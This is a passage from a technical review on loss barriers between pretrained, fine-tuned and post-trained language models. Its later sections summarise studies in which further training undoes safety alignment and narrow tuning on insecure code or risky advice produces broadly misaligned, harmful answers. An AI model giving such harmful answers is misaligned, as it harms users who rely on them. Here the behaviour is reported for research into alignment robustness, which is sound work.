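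These results do not rule out clusters in T5 like those found in BERT, because a few pairs can easily miss a small cluster. If 12 of every 100 models belong to the smaller cluster, a random pair contains one model from each cluster 21% of the time. The researchers ran each comparison three times, and about half the time, none of three random pairs would include models from both clusters. A barrier affecting only one model in 48, as on CoLA, would very likely be missed.

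In RoBERTa, however, Juneja and colleagues also found no clear clusters, and these models did much better on the lexical-overlap traps. They suggest that BERT would have benefited from more pretraining. Yet the convexity gaps were about as large among the RoBERTa models as among the BERT models. The other RoBERTa experiment may have found no drop because it measured performance at a limited number of points between a few pairs of models, and the convexity gap can be large even when the ordinary barrier is zero.

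Kwok and colleagues found that the effect of more pretraining depends on the model and the task.

| Pretrained network | Fine-tuned on | Effect of more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | The other of the two image sets | More stable |
| ViT-Base, an image transformer with 86 million weights | CIFAR-100 | Barriers about ten times as large after extra training on ImageNet |
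| MultiBERT at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps | Five language tasks | Largest barriers from the last checkpoint on two tasks |
| OLMo-1B at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens | GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | Later checkpoints could be less stable |

The ResNet-50 results agree with Neyshabur and colleagues' finding. When Kwok and colleagues started from a checkpoint 30% through pretraining or from the last one, disturbances of up to 1% of the initial weight scale left barriers between 0.00 and 0.01, but the fine-tuned copies were well apart in weight space. Barriers were much larger when the ResNet-50 started from random weights. The ViT comparison is less clean because the extra training used a different version of the ImageNet data and Kwok and colleagues did not have its exact learning-rate schedule.

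Among the language tasks, the last MultiBERT checkpoint was least stable on QNLI, in which the model judges whether a passage answers a question, and RTE, a small relative of MNLI. Kwok and colleagues suggest that MultiBERT may have overfitted its pretraining text, since the last checkpoint scored below the earlier ones on these tasks before fine-tuning. On QNLI, it scored 44%, while the earlier ones scored 52% and 54%.

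This evidence is weak because the model had not yet learned the task. Its loss of 0.70 is what guessing between two classes gives. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint had the highest accuracy of the three on QNLI (91%, against 89% and 84%) and was slightly better than the others on RTE. A checkpoint can therefore be a better starting point even if the final solution depends more on chance.

For the language results, Kwok and colleagues averaged over only two runs per setting. They also disturbed training only once, while ordinary training noise acts until the end, so this gives a lower bound on the effect of that noise. However, they measured the barriers on the training data, and some of the models had overfitted the fine-tuning task, so the barriers may overstate how differently two copies treat new examples.

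### Larger and decoder-only models

BERT is an encoder, which reads the text on both sides of each word. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. The OLMo experiment is the most direct test of a decoder-only model. As in BERT, earlier and larger disturbances produced larger barriers. The barriers also tended to grow with the distance between the copies, though this trend was weaker in BERT.

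Like Juneja and colleagues, Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuned copies of one language model can end up with a barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues did not use diagnostic sets such as HANS, so their experiments do not test Juneja and colleagues' other finding, that the basins correspond to different strategies. The evidence for barriers is therefore broader than the evidence for different strategies, which is still clearest for MNLI.

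Two recent tests found little or no barrier, though neither used a decoder-only language model. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of combining fine-tuned encoders, measured accuracy along the line between two seeds in 11 steps. For one training recipe, accuracy dipped by 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.5). For another, the dip was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero, and accuracy on the skill that the recipe was meant to teach stayed between 82.3% and 86.0%. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports low loss on the lines between copies of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The researchers trained these copies with SGD on three different samples, each containing one example per class. Both tests involve few seeds, so, like the T5 experiment, they could easily miss a rare cluster.

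*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes flat regions around the pretrained weights of larger language models, in which benchmark scores do not change at all. These regions are easier to see in bigger models. The measurements follow random directions, almost all of which gave the same result. Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions chosen to change the model's behaviour, so robustness to random changes does not imply that bigger models are more firmly settled or that two fine-tuned copies will reach the same solution.

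*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines how much fine-tuning adds to a model by replacing it with a single learned vector added at each layer. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small update to each weight matrix, reached 74.5%. Since the vector is the same for every input, the frozen pretrained model must compute whatever distinguishes one answer from another.

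This favours the view that pretraining determines most of what fine-tuning can reach. But BERT's clusters also had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so matching accuracy does not show that two methods lead to the same strategy. The constant part of LoRA's update also kept only 74% of the gain when the task was an arbitrary rule that the model could learn only during fine-tuning, such as a letter cipher, compared with 92% for simple operations like copying the input.

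### When the pretraining seed matters more

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, compared two sources of randomness, the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained 278 small decoder-only transformers that differed only in their initial weights and data order. The pretraining text described geometric relations among 5,175 cities, such as distances, without giving their coordinates. They fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the world, and the test examples mixed the two groups.

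The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Most learned the training version of the task well, with a median accuracy of 89%, whether or not they did well on the mixed examples. Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 data orders each. For strong and weak models, the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed. Only models near the boundary between success and failure, with about 20% to 30% accuracy, varied much between fine-tuning runs.

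They also tested whether the internal representation of the cities was responsible. They trained two weak models to imitate the internal activations of a strong one, and after fine-tuning, the weak models' accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%. Imitating the strong model's outputs instead left it at about 7%. Training Pythia-160M to imitate the deep layers of a stronger model raised its accuracy on a two-step reasoning test from 25.6% to 40.3%.

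For most of these models, pretraining largely determined how fine-tuning would generalize, which is the opposite of what the MNLI clusters suggest. The two results may be compatible if BERT's pretrained representation supports more than one strategy for MNLI about equally well, as the boundary models' representations do for the city task. In that case, the fine-tuning seed would matter only when the pretrained representation did not clearly favor one strategy. This could be tested by measuring barriers between fine-tuned copies of a boundary model and between fine-tuned copies of a strong one. Barriers should be common in the first group and rare in the second.

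## Whether post-training leaves the pretrained basin

Fine-tuned copies of one model can end in different basins from each other, as BERT's did on MNLI. Whether any of them has left the basin of the model they all started from is a separate question. For current language models, that question concerns post-training, which is all training after pretraining. It includes supervised tuning on example answers, preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Developers often publish the weights from before post-training (the base model) as well as those from after it, so researchers can compare a run's earlier weights with its later ones. Testing the trapping reading requires this comparison, which most sibling experiments leave out.

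### Two meanings of the pretrained basin

Post-training changes the loss, so "the pretrained basin" can mean a region where the pretraining loss is low, or the region that the new objective defines around the base weights. Suppose the pretraining loss is P and the new objective is N, each with one weight:

P(w) = w² and N(w) = (w − d)²

Post-training moves the base model from w = 0 to w = d. This raises P by d² but crosses no barrier, since P halfway along is d²/4, below the endpoint average of d²/2. The network is therefore still in the pretrained basin, though no longer at its minimum.

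The opposite can also happen. Let the pretraining loss be (w² − 1)², with the base model at w = +1, and let the new objective be (w + 1)². Post-training then moves w steadily down to −1. The new objective falls throughout, while the pretraining loss rises to 1 at w = 0 and returns to 0 at w = −1. The network has moved to another basin of the pretraining loss without crossing a barrier in the loss it was minimizing. Neither its training curve nor a test of pretraining ability at the end would show anything unusual.

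An experimenter therefore has to measure the pretraining loss along the line between the base and tuned weights. The post-training loss is less informative there because it usually falls along most of that line. It is more useful for comparing two separately tuned copies, which may have reached different solutions to the new task.

### How far the weights move

In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. For every weight matrix W in a transformer block, which is an attention layer with its MLP layer, Wang computed

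relative change = ‖W_tuned − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

where ‖W‖ is the norm of W. The average was 0.006 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, 0.015 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.045 for Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.110 and 0.156 for the two small Llama-3.2 models. The cosine between the old and new weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, was at least 0.99 in every pair.

Some older models moved much further. The relative change was 0.61 for the first Gemma model with 2 billion weights and 0.049 for its successor. For Mistral-7B, it was 0.14 in one version and 0.006 in a later one.

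These numbers would mean little if post-training reordered the neurons. Wang randomly reordered the MLP neurons in one block of a Qwen2.5 base model, which left the block's output unchanged but lowered the cosine between its MLP weights and the tuned model's from about 1.000 to 0.002. Post-training therefore leaves the neurons in place, so base and tuned weights can be compared without the alignment that Li and Shen had to perform on independently pretrained models.

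Wang suggests that the kind of post-training matters, since Mistral-7B-v0.3 relied mostly on supervised tuning and the Llama-3.2 models had more reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the models also differ in size, architecture and data. Small models may move more, as the smallest Qwen model moved more than the larger ones. Wang acknowledges that only a controlled study could separate these causes.

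A short distance also does not guarantee a low barrier. Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between distance and barrier height in fine-tuned BERT models, so one still has to measure the loss along the line between the two models.

### Interpolating between base and tuned weights

Wang did this on ordinary text, using 24 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each, at 11 points along each line. For four instruction-tuned models, the loss fell steadily from the tuned weights to the base weights and ended 0.04 to 0.09 lower. Since the loss never rose above its value at the tuned end, the barrier cannot be larger than the 0.09 difference between the two ends. This matches the first example, in which post-training moves a network up the side of its pretrained basin.

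The table covers three of these models and three others that behaved differently. The last column gives the largest rise in loss above its value at the tuned end.

| Model | Training after the base model | Cosine with the base | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Post-training | Above 0.999 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Post-training | Above 0.999 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Post-training | Above 0.999 | 0.00 |
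| Llama-3.2-1B | Post-training | 0.990 to 0.995 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Continued pretraining on code | 0.70 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Continued pretraining on mathematics | 0.53 | 7.75 |

One reason to doubt that the large values are barriers is that they measure the rise above the tuned model's loss, which includes any difference in loss between the two endpoints. For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rises from 3.22 at the tuned end to 5.91 at the base end, so the whole rise of about 2.7 is a difference between the endpoints. By Entezari and colleagues' formula, the barrier could be zero.

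The other reason is that the base end of the line does not seem to be the base model. Wang interpolated only the transformer blocks. The embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the final layers, which turn vectors into predictions, apparently kept their tuned values. If so, the endpoint combines base blocks with tuned outer layers. Its loss of 5.91 means a typical probability of 0.3% for the correct token, against 4% for the tuned model. It would be strange for a base model to predict Wikipedia text that much worse than its own instruction-tuned version. When Wang moved one block at a time, nearly all the damage came from the last block, which feeds directly into the final layers, and the middle blocks made no difference. A mismatch between base blocks and tuned final layers would produce this pattern.

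The same doubts apply to the Coder and Math models, though the evidence that something has changed is stronger there. Their weights point in quite different directions from the base model's. In the Coder model, moving any one of 27 of the 28 blocks back to its base values raised the loss by more than 0.1 at some point along the way, so the effect is not confined to the outer layers. These models seem likely to have left the linear basin of the base model, but the size of the barrier is unknown. It could be measured with models that are already public, by interpolating every weight and subtracting the straight-line mix of the endpoint losses from the loss along the path.

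In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) interpolated between Qwen3-4B-Base and several post-trained versions of it, including one tuned to reason at length before answering. On the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text, they found no sharp barrier. The loss increased towards the post-trained end, as in the first example.

The loss curves on instruction-following data, which is closer to the post-training objective, were also smooth. But this result is for smaller models, called students, made by removing about half of a model's layers and training the rest to imitate the full model. Half of that training used instruction data, so the students made from the base model had already learned some of what post-training teaches. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a base model that has never seen such data.

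Both studies judge the path mainly by loss, and loss on ordinary text may not reflect what post-training changed. When Wang replaced all the blocks of the tuned Mistral-7B with base blocks, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, hardly changed (61.5% against 61.1%), but its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 59.3% to 51.7%. Its free-form answers also shifted from following instructions to continuing the text, as a base model does. So pretraining loss can stay flat along the line between base and tuned weights while the way the model responds changes.

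### Averaging models and adding weight changes

Many practical methods rely on low loss barriers between models. Developers average separately tuned models, or add the weight change from one round of training to another model. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the success of these methods to the small changes fine-tuning makes to the weights, which typically keep a model in the same loss basin as its pretrained checkpoint. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses the same idea to justify interpolating between an instruction-tuned model and one trained to reason at length.

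If these methods work, they are indirect evidence about barriers. Good performance at the average of two tuned models rules out a high barrier at the midpoint between them, at least on the tasks tested. It does not show that either model is still connected to the base model, since both could have left the pretrained basin for the same new one.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between models that had each specialized in a different way through LoRA. The barrier grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35 even after five times a reference amount, when the models had badly overfitted. The paper concludes that LoRA keeps models in the pretrained basin by restricting them to small updates. However, a barrier of 0.35 is moderate, since it lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 30%. The paper also uses the older barrier formula, which can overstate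 the barrier when the endpoints differ. And because the measurement compares specialized models with each other, their distance from the base model's basin can only be inferred. Testing whether the small updates are the reason would require the same measurement on models that had trained all their weights.

A low loss barrier between two copies trained from the same base model means they can be averaged without a large increase in loss, but it does not guarantee that their weight changes can be added together. Suppose the loss is 0 for every weight w between −1 and 1 and rises steeply outside that range. From a base model at 0, one copy moves to 0.8 and another to 0.9. Every point between them has zero loss, but adding both changes to the base model gives 1.7, where the loss is high.

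Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this by training a student of the base model, recording how its weights changed, and adding that change to untrained students of the post-trained models. Without further training, the results for the Qwen3-4B models on mathematics came close to those of students trained separately. The method was less reliable on Llama and Olmo models.

To see why, they compared the transferred change with the change that separate training would have produced. The cosine between the two was 0.73 to 0.75 for most Qwen and Olmo models, 0.57 and 0.64 for the two models that reason at length, and 0.30 for Llama. The changes were about equally large in every case, so they differed mainly in direction. A change in the wrong direction can damage a model even within a single basin, so the failures are weak evidence for a barrier. The successes do suggest that the base and post-trained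 Qwen models respond to training in similar ways.

### How easily further training undoes alignment

Developers use post-training partly for alignment, which means making models refuse harmful requests and give answers that are safe to follow. Further training can quickly undo alignment. *An Emergent Mirage* by Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reviews earlier work, which found that models tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour and that larger models do so more strongly.

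The first example suggests why post-training might be easy to undo. At w = d, the pretraining loss still slopes back towards the base model, so any further training on ordinary text starts to undo the change immediately, without crossing a ridge. A flat or gently sloping path between base and tuned weights, as Wang and Zhou and colleagues found, would allow this. But quick reversal doesn't show that there is no ridge, because a large enough learning rate could also carry a model over one quickly.

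Rao and colleagues show that the speed of realignment can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful financial advice, then safe advice, then harmful advice again, using about 6,000 questions that each had a safe and a harmful answer. After the first phase, 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when they repeated the harmful training. The model therefore seemed to have settled permanently on the aligned behaviour.

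However, the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, much of the rapid realignment disappeared and they could misalign the model again. The apparent commitment had come largely from this superficial difference in length.

How far the weights can move before alignment fails also depends on the direction. The wide flat regions around pretrained models appear along random directions. In a model with 14 billion weights, a random step has only about 1/120,000 of its length in any one chosen direction, so it would almost never reveal a single direction in which safe behaviour breaks down quickly. Yet a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which changes each matrix it acts on along only one input direction and one output direction, was enough to misalign Rao and colleagues' model. The safe region can therefore be wide in nearly every direction but narrow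 in the ones that training finds.

### Sudden broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a striking example of an abrupt change in post-training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that tuning an aligned model on code with hidden security flaws could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Edward Turner and colleagues then reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter and reported that the direction of the adapter's weights turned suddenly during training. This resembles a late transition to a new solution.

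Rao and colleagues looked for the same turn using Turner and colleagues' measure. For each step t, they subtracted the adapter's weights at t from its weights five steps before and five steps after, then computed the cosine between the two differences. A straight path gives −1, a right-angle turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. In the first phase of training, the measure spiked at about step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

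Even a reliable turn would not show that the model had crossed a barrier. The loss 100x² + y² is a single bowl with no barriers, but a run that starts at (1, 1) first moves almost straight to x = 0 and then turns nearly 90 degrees to follow the valley floor towards y = 0.

The behavioural measure can also make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50. If the typical alignment score slid gradually from 40 to 20, the share of misaligned answers would jump, as exact-match scores do.

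In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a more regular pattern, in which models that reached a lower loss on the narrow harmful data were usually also more misaligned on other questions. They then looked for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but caused less misalignment elsewhere, by tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate during training. A higher learning rate can carry a run over a ridge in the loss, so these schedules were a reasonable way to look for other basins.

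None of the schedules found such a solution. When Zhang and colleagues used more test questions, the largest advantage of one run over another at equal or lower loss shrank, so it was probably noise. They point out that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that produce the same behaviour. Only measuring the loss barriers between the runs could distinguish these possibilities.

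There is some evidence that a narrower solution exists. In a comment, an author of the post *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy* reports that generally misaligned models had a lower loss on harmful medical advice than models trained to be misaligned only on medical questions. This helps explain why training reaches the general solution, but it doesn't show whether a barrier separates the two solutions, because that depends on the loss between them.

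The outcome also depends on the directions in which training can move the weights. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code, using LoRA updates of increasing rank. Higher-rank updates can change the weights in more directions. From rank 1 to rank 64, the share of misaligned answers among coherent prose responses fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, and the behaviour approached that of a fully fine-tuned model. A 14-billion-parameter model did not show the same pattern. Some of the broad misalignment therefore seems to come from restricting training to a few directions, rather than from a second basin that any run would fall into.

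Measuring the barrier would take little work in all these experiments. LoRA adds an update U to a fixed matrix W, so W + aU traces the straight line from the original model to the tuned one as a goes from 0 to 1. An experimenter only has to scale the update and measure the loss on ordinary text and on the narrow data. The comparison in the comment comes from a plot of loss against the scale of the update, but uses only the point at full scale. To find out whether the sudden change involves a choice between basins, one would also need to train two sibling runs from a checkpoint shortly before the change until both are misaligned.

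### Long reinforcement-learning runs

Most models in these studies moved only a short way from their base weights, which may be why no barrier appeared. Reinforcement learning can continue for much longer than supervised tuning because the model generates its own training examples. The Coder and Math models show that enough further training can move weights far from where they started, though these models were trained on a pretraining objective, not on rewards.

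The closest evidence on reinforcement learning is ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues found no sharp barrier between Qwen3-4B-Base and the version that reasons at length, while the Llama-3.2 models, which Wang describes as having had more reinforcement learning, moved furthest among the eight pairs. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, since each released model went through several kinds of training. A controlled test would train separate copies of one base model with supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, save checkpoints along each run, and measure the barrier in pretraining loss between each checkpoint and the base model. Comparing checkpoints at equal distances from the base would show whether reinforcement learning moves the weights somewhere different or only further in the same directions.
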